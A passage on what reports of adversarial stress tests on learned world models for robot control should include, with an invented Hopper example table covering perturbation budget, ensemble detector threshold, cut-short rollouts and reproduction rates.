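A report should give readers enough information to judge whether the failures are real. Here is an invented example for the Hopper.

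| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The model's data | One million steps from three policies on a level floor, with no added load |
| What the adversary could change | All eleven entries of the state, by a total distance of up to 0.03 per step, for 40 steps |
| Detector | Largest difference between the predictions of five networks |
| Threshold | 0.4, the 99th percentile on recordings held back from training |
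| Rollouts cut short | 20% with the adversary, 3% without it |
| Failures reproduced outside the model | 21 of 30 chosen at random, in a simulator with a heavier torso |

The description of the data shows which hazards the model could not have learned. The share of rollouts cut short shows whether the threshold had any effect and how much of the test it removed. Seo and Bajcsy end a rollout as soon as its score passes the threshold, and they keep the world model and the detector fixed while they train their safety filter. A program that retrains either one during the test should report when it recalibrated the threshold.

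The report should also define failure, because the same video could count as a success under one definition and a failure under another. Zhang and colleagues instructed their automatic video judges to count a task as a success once the robot completes it, even if the result is later undone. In StressDream's block-stacking task, a block that falls off after stacking counts as a failure.

Finally, a report of the reproduction rate should include the number of replays. With 21 of 30 failures reproduced, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%.
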